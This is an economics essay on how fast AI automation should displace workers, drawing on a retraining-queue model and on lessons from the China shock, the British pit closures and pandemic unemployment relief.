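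Shortening the transition further, from 4.4 years to 2.2, would be worthwhile only if AI raised productivity even more, by at least 11.0 percent judged by the welfare measure or 17.5 percent judged by output.

### Why scarcer capacity does not always make speed costlier

As retraining capacity shrinks, the gains required to offset the additional harm of a fast transition rise at first, then fall.

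| Most workers placed per year | Gain needed to justify the faster path (welfare) | Gain needed (output) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 million | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 4.5 million | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 2.2 million | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 1.1 million | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.75 million | 7.6% | 13.6% |

A town could lose 100 jobs at a rate of about 7 a year over 15 years or 25 a year over four. A college that can retrain 25 people a year could keep up with either pace. A college that can retrain 7 a year could keep up with the slow layoffs but not the fast ones. If it can retrain only one a year, most people give up at either pace, so speed makes less difference. The thresholds measure the extra harm from going faster, which is greatest when a system can handle all or part of a slow transition but not a fast one. Total harm is still greatest where capacity is lowest.

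This weakens a policy conclusion in the February 2026 version of *Too Fast to Adjust*. Levy Yeyati argued there that governments should invest in retraining capacity and then let adoption accelerate, because a stronger system makes a faster transition worthwhile. The November figures still support that conclusion if capacity is already large, since doubling it from 4.5 to 9 million more than halves the gain needed to justify acceleration on either measure. But if a country nearly tripled a very small capacity, from 0.75 to 2.2 million, acceleration would be harder to justify than before, even though more displaced workers would get jobs at either speed.

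### The cost each displacement imposes on others

An employer who displaces a worker also lengthens the wait for everyone already in the queue. When displacement peaks in the slow transition, about 60 percent of a newcomer's chance of a placement comes at the expense of other people. Levy Yeyati estimates the total cost of one more displacement at that point at 2.51 years of average pay, or about $185,000 at the wage he uses. The displaced worker bears 1.22 years of that cost, and the rest of the queue bears 1.29 years, or about $95,000. The loss to the rest of the queue would fall to 0.31 years of pay if capacity doubled and rise to 1.85 years if it halved.

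Employers have a reason to automate at the wrong time when the cost falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality. A displacement five years after the peak has a total cost of 1.22 years of pay, less than at the peak, partly because conditions have changed and partly because later costs are discounted. Suppose a firm would gain $60,000 by replacing a clerk at the peak instead of five years later. If it doesn't have to compensate anyone, it will go ahead, although waiting would have saved workers about $95,000.

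There is some evidence of such spillovers. Levy Yeyati cites an experiment by Bruno Crépon and colleagues, who found that helping some job seekers can keep others from getting jobs they otherwise would have. However, those people were competing for jobs rather than waiting for training places.

Automation can also hurt other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a market in which displaced workers cut their spending and every firm loses sales. If ten equal firms share the market, each bears only a tenth of the loss its own automation causes, so all ten automate too much. A tax on each firm equal to the other nine tenths of that loss would correct this, provided the government could observe how much each firm automates. Levy Yeyati leaves lost spending out of his calculation, so he may understate the harm from rapid automation in a weak economy.

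### What the results depend on

The biggest uncertainty is capacity, which Levy Yeyati did not measure. His main estimate, 4.5 million workers a year, is the peak of the slow transition. Formal retraining reaches far fewer people. In the 2024 programme year, 37,119 displaced workers received training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal training law. That is less than 1 percent of 4.5 million, and about a twentieth of the smallest capacity in the table above.

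Most displaced workers, however, find new jobs without a government course. At October's pace, American employers hire about 65 million people a year, more than four times the peak of the fast transition, and Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports plenty of vacancies. Displaced workers could not fill all of these jobs. When a nurse moves from one hospital to another and the first hospital hires a replacement, that counts as two hires, but a laid-off bookkeeper is qualified for neither job. The number of displaced workers that employers could absorb is probably far above the number of training places and far below the number of hires. That range is too wide to tell whether the slow transition would create a long queue.

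Retraining capacity might also shrink as AI improves. Levy Yeyati assumes that retrained workers go where AI is not competing with them. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for the same vacancies and can fill them without a search. In the simulation, most dismissed workers find jobs again, but AI ends up doing about a third of the work.

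But governments and colleges can add retraining places. If capacity grows by 5 percent a year, the welfare threshold for the faster path falls from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. The improvement is modest because the places arrive late. Capacity would be 44 percent larger when displacement peaked in the slow transition, but only 12 percent larger at the peak of the fast one. For the even faster 2.2-year transition, the same growth raises the threshold from 11.0 to 12.2 percent because the 4.4-year path used for comparison benefits more from the added places.

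Total automation matters more than most other assumptions. If AI eventually automates 25 percent of work instead of 35 percent, the welfare threshold drops to 3.8 percent, and at 45 percent it rises to 9.9 percent. With Goldman's 9 percent, even the fast transition would peak at 2.25 percent of the workforce a year, which is below Levy Yeyati's main capacity figure. There might still be a queue for retraining, because the model does not count the 2.5 million people whom employers already displace each year, and they need places too.

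The jump in exits from 8 to 26 percent also relies on a reaction that nobody has observed. Levy Yeyati measures the value of staying in the queue against a benchmark of about 13 years' average pay. With his parameters, a fall in that value from 80 to 70 percent of the benchmark raises the annual exit rate from under 1 percent to about 27 percent. He based the strength of this reaction on evidence that longer unemployment benefits keep people looking for work. But the benefit extension he used was worth about a month's pay to a worker, and this fall is worth more than a year's. The welfare threshold barely moved when he tried stronger and weaker reactions, although they all followed the same type of curve.

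He also treats displaced workers of all ages alike, although the exit rate in his survey data was 4 percent for ages 20 to 34 and 18 percent for ages 55 to 67. In *Too Old to Adjust* (April 2026), Levy Yeyati assumes that older workers retrain more slowly and are more likely to give up. Under these assumptions, the best transition lasts about 13 years if three quarters of the displaced are young, and about 18 years if only a third are. This suggests that countries with older workforces should want slower adoption, even though ageing countries that are short of workers have more reason to automate.

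### Whether governments should slow automation down

The February version of the model had a single best speed of adoption, slower than firms would choose. Levy Yeyati dropped that claim in November and now only compares one speed with another. Other economists have tried to work out the best policy directly, using earlier waves of automation.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) also find that firms automate too fast, in their case because displaced workers cannot borrow against the better pay they expect later. A machinist who will earn a good wage again in five years still has to pay this month's rent, so lost income hurts her most at the start, and firms ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate. This result does not depend on a queue, since a worker's wait in their model is the same however many others are waiting.

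Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. The best policy they found is a temporary tax on investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises slightly over ten years and then fades to almost nothing by year 25. With it, automation would take 22 years to get halfway, instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupations would gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19 percent and later generations 0.08 percent.

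The overall gain from slowing automation is only 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper had estimated it at 4 percent, so the case for slowing automation can be strong or weak depending on details of the model. They found larger gains when the wage gap between automated and other workers grew faster than in the past, which a rapid AI transition might cause. Giving displaced workers the same benefit in cash would cost about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total.

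Better unemployment insurance would deal with much of the problem Beraja and Zorzi describe, because workers with enough income do not need to borrow. It would help less with the retraining queue Levy Yeyati describes, because higher benefits would persuade more people to stay in the queue but also make it longer.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) also supports a temporary tax but finds no benefit from slower technological progress itself. A machine that costs $100,000 illustrates the difference. If the government adds a $5,000 tax, a firm that would have saved $101,000 with the machine no longer buys it, and the economy loses $1,000. Firms that would save more than $105,000 still buy it, and the government can share out the tax they pay. If slower progress makes the machine cost $105,000 instead, every buyer loses $5,000 and nobody receives it.

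Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on automating routine jobs would have been 7.5 to 10 percent between 1985 and 1995, falling to about 1 percent by 2020. In their model, faster progress always makes people better off on average if the right tax is in place. The government would not need the tax if it could identify the people harmed by automation and pay them directly. In practice, it would have trouble identifying them, as Trade Adjustment Assistance has.

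Lehr and Restrepo also suggest that workers adjust much more slowly than Levy Yeyati assumes. To explain why people in routine jobs fell so far behind others after 1985, they estimate that only 2.7 percent of those workers moved each year into occupations that automation had not disrupted. At that rate, fewer than a quarter would have moved after ten years. At Levy Yeyati's rate of 1.26 a year, more than 70 percent of displaced workers would be back in work within a year if there were no queue.

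The two estimates measure different things. Levy Yeyati counts a worker as placed once she has finished a course and has a job, while Lehr and Restrepo count her only once she has left the occupations where pay is falling. Many people finish a course and find a job but remain in those occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people who had lost full-time jobs they had held for at least three years and were working full-time again by January 2026. Only about 49 percent of them earned as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier.

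## How institutions responded to deindustrialization and import competition

In Levy Yeyati's model, displaced workers start to give up when there are more of them than retraining can place in jobs. Two past episodes show how workers and governments responded to large industrial job losses: the surge of Chinese imports into the United States after about 2000, which economists call the China shock, and the closure of Britain's coal mines in the 1980s and 1990s. Both governments set up programmes to help people into new work, but disability and retirement benefits paid out far more.

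### How economists measured the China shock

China opened its economy to foreign trade and investment on a large scale from 1992 and joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Between 1991 and 2007, Chinese goods rose from 0.6 to 4.6 percent of American spending on goods, while the share of working-age Americans with factory jobs fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. Automation was also eliminating factory jobs, so the national figures cannot show how much of the fall was due to imports.

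Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, got around this by comparing 722 commuting zones. Some had specialised in goods that China began to export, such as furniture and toys, and others had not. The economists measured each zone's exposure roughly as follows:

exposure = sum over all industries of (zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ workers in the zone

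If a zone has 100,000 workers and 2 percent of America's furniture jobs, a $10 billion rise in Chinese furniture imports adds $2,000 per worker to its exposure. Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more furniture overall, which would help American factories. The economists therefore used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise that came from China's growing ability to export.

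Between 2000 and 2007, a zone more exposed to import competition than three quarters of the others lost an extra 4.5 percent of its manufacturing jobs, compared with a zone more exposed than only a quarter. In the more exposed zone, the share of adults in work also fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and weekly earnings fell by an extra 0.8 percent.

Comparing places shows how much worse those exposed to import competition did, but it does not give a national total. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimated that Chinese competition directly eliminated 560,000 factory jobs between 1999 and 2011, about a tenth of the decline in manufacturing employment. Including job losses at suppliers, such as a sawmill that loses business when a furniture factory closes, raised the estimate to almost 2 million, half of them outside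 manufacturing. A separate estimate from local labour markets, which also captures the effect of laid-off workers spending less in local shops, was 2.4 million.

Those totals average 165,000 to 200,000 jobs a year, little more than 0.1 percent of the labour force. National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the "China Shock"* (2024) compares the estimates with the five million American workers who leave their jobs in a typical month. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank that studies regional economies, agrees that losses on this scale would have gone unnoticed amid ordinary turnover if they had been spread evenly. Instead they fell heavily on manufacturing towns in the Midwest and South. The substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues, with 400,000 more people out of work each year, is at least twice as large nationally.

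### What happened to the workers and their towns

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that laid-off workers mostly had not moved to growing industries or regions, though economists had expected them to. Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but exposed places still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. About 86 percent of their loss of manufacturing employment showed up as a lower overall employment rate. Only immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers.

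The damage was concentrated in places with few graduates. Hickory and Raleigh, in North Carolina, were both in areas among the country's most exposed to import competition, but their workforces differed. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age people around Hickory had factory jobs and 16 percent had a bachelor's degree, compared with 17 percent and 34 percent around Raleigh. In places with fewer graduates than the median, jobs outside manufacturing declined too, and few people left. Better-educated places also lost factory jobs, but many residents moved away, and a larger share of those who stayed eventually found other work.

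*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) suggests that lasting exit from work was less common than earlier research had implied. The study used payroll records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. In the first decade, factory workers in areas exposed to import competition fell behind factory workers elsewhere in employment, but most of that gap had closed by 2019. Many had moved into lower-paid work outside manufacturing in the same area, and those who had earned least at the start recovered least.

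After 2010, towns exposed to import competition more than replaced the jobs they had lost, but most of their former factory workers did not share in the gains. Autor and colleagues found that young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs accounted for almost all of the recovery. The share of residents with jobs stayed low because older workers were less likely to move away than workers elsewhere. A government that looked only at job counts would have concluded that the adjustment had succeeded.

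Even workers who found new jobs could lose a lot. According to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, most of displaced workers' losses come from lower pay in their next job rather than from time unemployed.

### Which benefits replaced the lost wages

In their 2013 study, Autor and colleagues also estimated how government payments changed in places exposed to Chinese imports. The table shows how much annual payments per resident rose over ten years for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker.

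| Payment | Rise per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement benefits | $10.00 |
| Social Security disability insurance | $8.40 |
| Income assistance for poor households | $7.20 |
| Education and training assistance | $3.71 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| All transfers | $57.73 |

Disability insurance payments rose more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress created for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The estimate for disability insurance is precise, unlike those for medical benefits, unemployment insurance and trade assistance. Using data up to 2019, the same economists found that Social Security and Medicare accounted for most of the increase in transfers, while programmes for poor households hardly responded.

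Disability insurance pays people whose medical condition prevents them from holding a job. A 58-year-old machinist with a bad back might manage in a plant where he knows the work and his foreman lets him avoid heavy lifting. If the plant closes, no other employer may take him on, and his back then qualifies him for a benefit he didn't need before. He doesn't have to prove that imports closed the plant. Most people who start receiving disability insurance stay on it until they retire or die, so claimants accumulate more than they do in temporary assistance programs.

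In a study of individual Social Security records cited in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018), workers hurt by trade turned to disability insurance rather than trade assistance. Data on payments to a whole area could not show this, because they do not identify which residents received the money.

Together, these benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income. For the same $1,000 of imports, wages fell by $549 a year per working-age adult. If two thirds of residents are of working age, transfers rose by about $87 per working-age adult, or a sixth of the loss.

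### Trade Adjustment Assistance from 1962 to 2022

President John F. Kennedy proposed Trade Adjustment Assistance together with lower tariffs, and Congress passed both in 1962. The program was supposed to avoid delays in recognizing the problem and deciding how to respond, because the aid would already be law when imports rose. But officials approved no applications until November 1969.

Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974 and required a decision within 60 days. According to Leibenluft, officials approved help for 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, including nearly 700,000 in 1980 alone. President Ronald Reagan's administration responded to the rising cost by lowering benefits and judging applications more strictly. The share of applications approved fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. Far fewer workers applied after that, perhaps because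 many thought the programme had ended.

By the time of the China shock, getting help began with a petition to the Labor Department, due within a year of a layoff. Groups of three or more workers filed 38 percent of petitions, employers filed 36 percent, and unions and state career centres filed the rest. An investigator in Washington then checked whether the layoffs were due to imports, to the employer moving production abroad, or to lost business with another firm that trade had hurt. If the investigator approved the petition, it covered everyone the plant laid off from as early as a year before the filing until two years after the decision.

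Each worker then had to enrol in training to receive most of the help. Hyman puts the typical value of this help at $7,500 a year for the course and $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits. The help was generous, but a worker had to hear about the programme, find a suitable course and commit to it soon after losing her job. Official evaluations described people choosing a new career while still in shock from the layoff.

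Leibenluft compares the roughly two million jobs lost to Chinese competition with the 130,000 workers a year whom the programme covered between 2004 and 2006. The comparison is too harsh because it sets a total for many years against an annual figure. Job losses averaged 165,000 a year, not far above the number of workers approved, although the programme covered imports from every country and net job losses understate layoffs. The larger failure was low take-up after approval. Fewer than 50,000 people a year started training, and the 2012 Mathematica evaluation estimated that only 25 to 45 percent of workers offered the benefits used them.

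Congress expanded the programme in August 2002, eight months after China joined the World Trade Organization, mainly because Democrats demanded it in return for supporting new trade deals. A larger expansion in February 2009 extended training allowances and covered service workers for the first time, including call-centre workers whose jobs had moved to India. In fiscal year 2010, officials approved about 280,000 workers, the most since 1980. Chinese competition stopped growing at about the same time, and the recession probably caused many of the applications.

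Help for whole towns was even slower. After the North American Free Trade Agreement, Congress created a fund in 1993 for counties that lost jobs, but it took more than three years to write the rules and begin paying out. The fund received less than $45 million in total. Congress added another community programme in 2009 but repealed it by 2012.

Because of political disputes over trade deals, Congress extended Trade Adjustment Assistance only for short periods. In the 1980s, states had to apply for administrative funding every year, so they could not hire permanent advisers. The programme lapsed in 2022 when Congress failed to renew it, and now serves only workers approved before then.

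### Whether retraining worked for those who got it

Participants did better than the programme's reputation suggests, at least for a time. In Hyman's study of roughly 300,000 workers, assistance made those from high-unemployment areas about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Participants gained $50,000 in earnings over ten years, a third of it from higher wages and the rest from working more.

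By the tenth year, however, participants earned no more per year than comparable workers who had not received help. Hyman suspects that their new skills had become obsolete, since most had taken short vocational courses. He estimates the programme's annual return at between zero and 9.1 percent, and considers this a lower bound because many of the people he counts as receiving help never took it up. His sample consists mainly of stand-alone factories in 24 states, so it provides little evidence about office workers.

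A newer study, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, examined 1.9 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 and compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the increase to people moving into less exposed occupations.

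Those results are encouraging, but the people who chose training may have been more motivated than those who did not. Employers were also hiring heavily for much of 2022–2024. A former office clerk could retrain as a medical assistant because clinics needed medical assistants. If AI displaced hundreds of thousands of clerks in the same year, many of them would compete for the same jobs.

Leibenluft points to "sectoral" training as a better model. These programmes prepare people for particular local jobs, work closely with employers and help trainees with problems such as childcare. Evaluations have found large, lasting gains. But the courses are expensive, and they depend on growing industries that need staff.

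### British coalfields after the pit closures

Britain's coal industry employed roughly 200,000 people when its miners went on strike in March 1984 over planned pit closures. By the mid-1990s, about nine in ten of those jobs were gone. Many pits were the only large employer in their village, so the losses were even more concentrated than those from Chinese imports.

Unemployment figures left out much of the effect. In the 1990s, Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University accounted for the job losses in the coalfields by adding up changes in employment, migration, commuting and unemployment. They found that registered unemployment was little different from before the main closures. The largest adjustment was a rise in the number of men outside the labour force, especially men classed as permanently sick.

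Britain's benefit rules made it likely that former miners would move onto invalidity benefit. Unemployment benefit lasted a year. After that, a former miner could receive only means-tested help, and his redundancy payment or his wife's wages could disqualify him. If a doctor certified that he was too ill to work, he could instead receive invalidity benefit, which paid more, had no time limit and did not require him to look for a job. Job centre staff had little reason to discourage a move that reduced the unemployment count. Across Britain, the number of people on sickness and disability benefits of this kind roughly tripled between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s.

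Few of these men were faking. Mining damages lungs, backs and hearing, and many miners had worked for years with conditions that would have stopped them from getting a new job. Beatty and Fothergill call them "hidden unemployed" because men in similar health had jobs in the prosperous south-east of England.

Later research found a slow and partial recovery. By 2004, new jobs for men in other industries had replaced about 60 percent of the roughly 220,000 jobs the coalfields had lost since 1981. A 2014 follow-up by Fothergill and colleagues found that 8.4 percent of working-age adults in the former coalfields were receiving incapacity benefits, compared with 6.2 percent nationally. The areas had 50 jobs for every 100 working-age residents, versus 67 nationally. By then, many of the original miners had reached pension age, so the shortage of jobs was affecting people who had never worked in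 a pit.

### How long each government took

The lags in the table run from China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and from the start of the miners' strike in March 1984.

| Lag | China shock, United States | Pit closures, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | About 12 years until *The China Syndrome* appeared in October 2013 | None for the closures; about 12 years until Beatty and Fothergill's 1996 study of hidden unemployment |
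| Decision | 8 months to the first expansion of trade assistance; 7 years to cover service workers | Months to set up a job-creation agency for miners; over 13 years to a national task force on the coalfields, in October 1997 |
| Delivery | Up to 60 days for a typical decision on a petition, but often months or years from layoff to help | About two years from the task force to the Coalfields Regeneration Trust, which began work in 1999 |

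These dates are approximate, since people in the affected towns knew about the problem long before economists published on it. China's export boom had also begun almost a decade before 2001. Autor and colleagues write that many economists and policymakers remained untroubled for nearly two decades after the boom started.

The British government knew the mine closures were coming because it owned the mines and planned to close them. Despite this early warning, Britain took 13 years to organise help on a national scale. In the United States, Congress expanded assistance before economists had measured the damage from import competition, because it was bargaining over trade deals. However, most eligible workers did not use the programme it expanded.

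### Whether workers exposed to AI would cope better

Several commentators have used the China shock as a warning about AI. The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* (2025), for example, argues that the United States should prepare for AI by retraining workers before they lose their jobs. The Economic Innovation Group thinks the comparison is reassuring, because AI threatens the kinds of people and places that coped well with Chinese imports.

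It compared the 5 percent of workers in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 with workers exposed to AI. It identified the second group using a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks people could do in half the time with AI. The table uses the broadest definition of exposure, which covers occupations where people could do at least half their tasks that quickly.

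| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| High school diploma or less | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed commuting zones | 5.8 times the average | 1.2 times the average |

Over 16 years, low-paid workers in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports lost 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings, compared with similar workers in less exposed industries. The best-paid third lost almost nothing, because many left for other firms before the mass layoffs. Better-educated workers are also more willing to move, and their skills are useful to more employers. Higher earners probably have larger savings, though the Economic Innovation Group did not measure savings.

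Graduates coped well with Chinese imports partly because growing industries elsewhere were hiring them. An engineer at a failing furniture company in Hickory could take a job at a software firm in Raleigh. If AI reduces demand for graduates in general, leaving a failing employer early or moving to another city will help much less. AI exposure is spread evenly, which protects towns from sudden collapse but leaves fewer unaffected places to move to.

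The Economic Innovation Group accepts that a much faster and larger shock would make historical comparisons useless, but it considers such a shock unlikely because data centres take time to build. It also argues that lower interest rates would work better against nationwide job losses than against losses in a few towns. But the extra spending that lower rates encourage does little for people whose occupation is shrinking.

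Averages also hide the workers most likely to need public help. Among the trainees Hyman, Lahey and colleagues studied, the most common occupations highly exposed to AI were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Many of these workers probably have more in common with the low-paid factory workers who lost the most than with lawyers or financial analysts.

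Disability insurance may also cover fewer people displaced by AI. When American officials decide whether an applicant could do a different job, they consider her age, education and past work as well as her health. A 58-year-old machinist with a bad back and no diploma has a fairly strong case. A 40-year-old accountant with the same back problem can still work at a desk, so officials would probably reject her claim even if nobody was hiring accountants.

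## How fast pandemic relief reached people

Governments responded to the job losses of 2020 much faster than they had to deindustrialization. In the week ending 4 April, Americans filed about 6.2 million new claims for unemployment insurance, more than twice the number of jobs that Chinese competition eliminated between 1999 and 2011. Congress had already approved extra benefits, and the first states began paying them within days. But millions of people waited a month or more for their money, and criminals stole tens of billions of dollars.

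### The American programmes, from March 2020 to September 2021

The CARES Act added three temporary programmes to ordinary unemployment insurance. The first paid every recipient an extra $600 a week. The second, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered freelancers and others without ordinary insurance, and is Evermore's example of a rushed programme. The third gave up to 13 more weeks of benefits to people whose benefits had run out. The federal government paid for all three, but the states had to run them.

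Most of the dates below come from GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* and from Boesch, Lim and Nunn (2021), in *What did and didn't work in unemployment insurance during the pandemic*. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15–21 March 2020 | Americans file about 3 million new claims, more than ten times as many as the week before |
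| 27 March | President Donald Trump signs the CARES Act |
| 29 March–4 April | New claims peak at about 6.2 million, over 30 times the level a year earlier |
| 5 April | The Labor Department issues its first rules for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance |
| 6 April | Illinois, one of the fastest states, starts paying the extra $600 |
| 12 April | Texas starts paying Pandemic Unemployment Assistance |
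| 13 April | Half the states are paying the extra $600 |
| 2 May | 33 of 53 states and territories are paying Pandemic Unemployment Assistance |
| 12 June | Kentucky starts paying it, 77 days after the law |
| 25 July | The extra $600 ends in most states |
| 27 December | A new law extends the programmes and adds $300 a week |
| 6 September 2021 | The programmes expire, after 20 states had already left Pandemic Unemployment Assistance |

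Kentucky's date is in dispute. The state told federal auditors that it began paying after six days, which would be before the Labor Department had published any rules.

Opening dates also make the new programme look faster than it was. New York reported its first payments on 13 April but paid only about 7,000 people that month, compared with 568,000 in May. Wisconsin opened its programme on 21 May and paid fewer than 1,000 people by the end of the month, about 6,000 in June and 17,000 in July.

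The lags in recognising the crisis and deciding on a response almost disappeared. The Senate passed the bill late on 25 March, hours before the Labor Department published the first weekly count of unemployment claims in the millions. Within two days of the bill becoming law, 53 of the 59 eligible states and territories had signed agreements to run the new programmes. Nearly all of the later delay was in delivering the benefits.

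### How long people waited

The Labor Department expects states to make 87 percent of first payments within two or three weeks. Almost every state met that standard before the pandemic, according to Stateline's *Unemployment Payments Weeks Late in Nearly Every State* (2020). On 1 November 2020, only North Dakota, Rhode Island and Wyoming met it. South Dakota made 18.8 percent of its first payments on time.

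The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that 67 percent of payments nationally were on time between April and June 2020, and 51 percent between July and September. Part of that decline comes from the government counting a claim only once the state pays it. The simple claims that states paid in April counted as on time, and the difficult ones were not counted as late until states paid them in August. The figures left out people who were still waiting.

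The Century Foundation, a think tank, found that states had paid only 47 percent of the 29.4 million initial claims people filed in March and April. More than 15 million claims remained unpaid, although some were duplicates or came from people who did not qualify.

At least 6.2 million people waited a month or more for relief. The longest delays continued well after the first surge. According to NECN, a New England news channel, more than 14 percent of applicants who received a first payment in June 2021 had waited at least 70 days, compared with less than 1 percent before the pandemic. By mid-2021, the differences between states had little to do with the initial shock. In May, Rhode Island made 96 percent of first payments on time, while Ohio made 34 percent on time.

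### Why the state offices could not keep up

State unemployment offices were short of staff when the pandemic claims arrived. Federal grants for running unemployment insurance depend partly on the number of claims, so they shrink when few people are losing jobs. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* shows that this funding fell from about $3.2 billion in 2010 to $2.5 billion in 2019, a cut of almost a third after inflation. The Century Foundation's *States Still Challenged in Making Timely Unemployment Payments to Laid Off Workers* reports that administrative funding just before the pandemic was the lowest in fifty years.

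Hiring could not make up the difference quickly. Twelve states had an average of 816 full-time employees working on unemployment insurance before the CARES Act. By the end of July 2020 they had almost 3,000, including contractors, or 3.7 times as many. But in the six states GAO studied, claims between March and May were at least 11 times as high as a year earlier, and 34 times as high in Michigan. New staff also needed training. Arizona normally spent six to eight weeks preparing people to decide claims, and shortened the course to five. Minnesota officials calculated that the federal staffing formula called for about 4,000 people, which they considered impractical.

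Old software added to the delays. Many states still ran systems from the 1970s, which few programmers knew how to change. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that states that had replaced their systems opened Pandemic Unemployment Assistance 8 days sooner on average than states still planning to, and opened the extra 13 weeks of benefits 15 days sooner. The advantage was modest, and new software did not guarantee good service. Florida had finished modernising, yet it paid only 39 percent of ordinary claimants on time in the year to March 2021. Some callers there waited eight hours or more to speak to someone.

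The software also limited what Congress could offer. Many economists and officials wanted to raise benefits to a higher percentage of each worker's former pay, but too many states could not reprogram their systems to calculate those amounts. Adding the same amount to every payment was much easier. Congress settled on $600 a week because it was roughly the gap between the average weekly wage and the average weekly benefit.

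The flat $600 weekly supplement replaced a much larger share of former pay for low-paid workers. Someone who had earned $400 a week and qualified for $200 in ordinary benefits received $800, twice their former pay. Someone who had earned $2,000 and qualified for $500 received $1,100, or 55 percent. Boesch and colleagues show that total benefits ranged from less than half of former pay for the highest earners to more than three times former pay for the lowest. The evidence they cite suggests that the supplement did not discourage people from working in the first months, when few jobs were available.

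Covering new groups was harder still. States already have wage records from an ordinary claimant's employer, but a freelance photographer has no employer to confirm how much she earned or why her work stopped. States also had to confirm that each applicant did not qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance before approving the new benefit. Wisconsin's software could not pay someone it had just rejected, so staff had to find a workaround. Arizona hired a company to build a separate system, which opened just over six weeks after the law passed.

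To save time, most states first paid everyone in the new programme the minimum benefit, then recalculated it when people sent in proof of their earnings. This got some money out sooner, but staff had to handle many claims twice.

### How much money went to fraud

For the first nine months, applicants to Pandemic Unemployment Assistance could certify their own eligibility without proving they had ever worked. They could also claim for past weeks, so a successful false claim might bring in thousands of dollars at once. Criminals used stolen identities to apply in several states. Of the states that answered the auditors' survey, 54 percent had suspended some of their controls to pay people faster.

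Official estimates of the losses vary widely because they cover different things.

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fraud that states had identified, April 2020 to December 2021 | $2.9 billion |
| Likely fraud in four states, March to September 2020 | $9.9 billion |
| All improper payments in the same four states and months | $30.4 billion (range $28.3–32.5 billion) |
| Estimated fraud nationwide over the whole pandemic | $100–135 billion |

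The first figure includes only fraud that states had found and reported. In September 2023, the Government Accountability Office published a national estimate that fraud made up 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits states paid during the pandemic.

The two middle figures come from auditors who examined 214 claims in California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan. They classified 42 percent of the money as improper and 14 percent as likely fraud. An improper payment may still have gone to someone who needed it. Michigan had the highest rate, 68 percent, largely because the state at first failed to ask applicants to Pandemic Unemployment Assistance to confirm they were able and available to work. The auditors chose the four states partly because they seemed risky, so the results do not apply to the whole country.

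Of 98 sampled claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, 22 were probably fraudulent, compared with 3 of 116 ordinary unemployment claims. The ordinary programme faced the same surge in claims, but it could check them against employers' records.

Many states took a long time to pay claims and still had fraud. Fraud also caused delays. Officials in three states told GAO that they froze suspicious accounts while they investigated, and honest claimants whose accounts were frozen could not get paid until staff cleared them. After Congress required proof of employment in December 2020, Michigan had to review claims it had already processed.

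### Britain's furlough scheme

Britain paid employers to keep their staff. Under the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, an employer could put workers on furlough, or temporary leave, and the government would cover 80 percent of their wages, up to £2,500 a month. The National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, built it. (The National Audit Office scrutinises public spending for the British parliament.)

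The government announced the scheme on 20 March 2020 and opened it on 20 April. The tax authority's programmers finished the work in four weeks, although large projects usually took them at least 18 months. Almost all employers received their money within six working days of applying.

British employers already reported each worker's pay to the tax authority, which could use those records to confirm that the jobs existed. In the first six months, officials dealt with about 1.2 million employers rather than nearly 10 million workers. An American office had to decide whether each applicant had lost their job for an acceptable reason, while a British employer could claim for a whole department at once.

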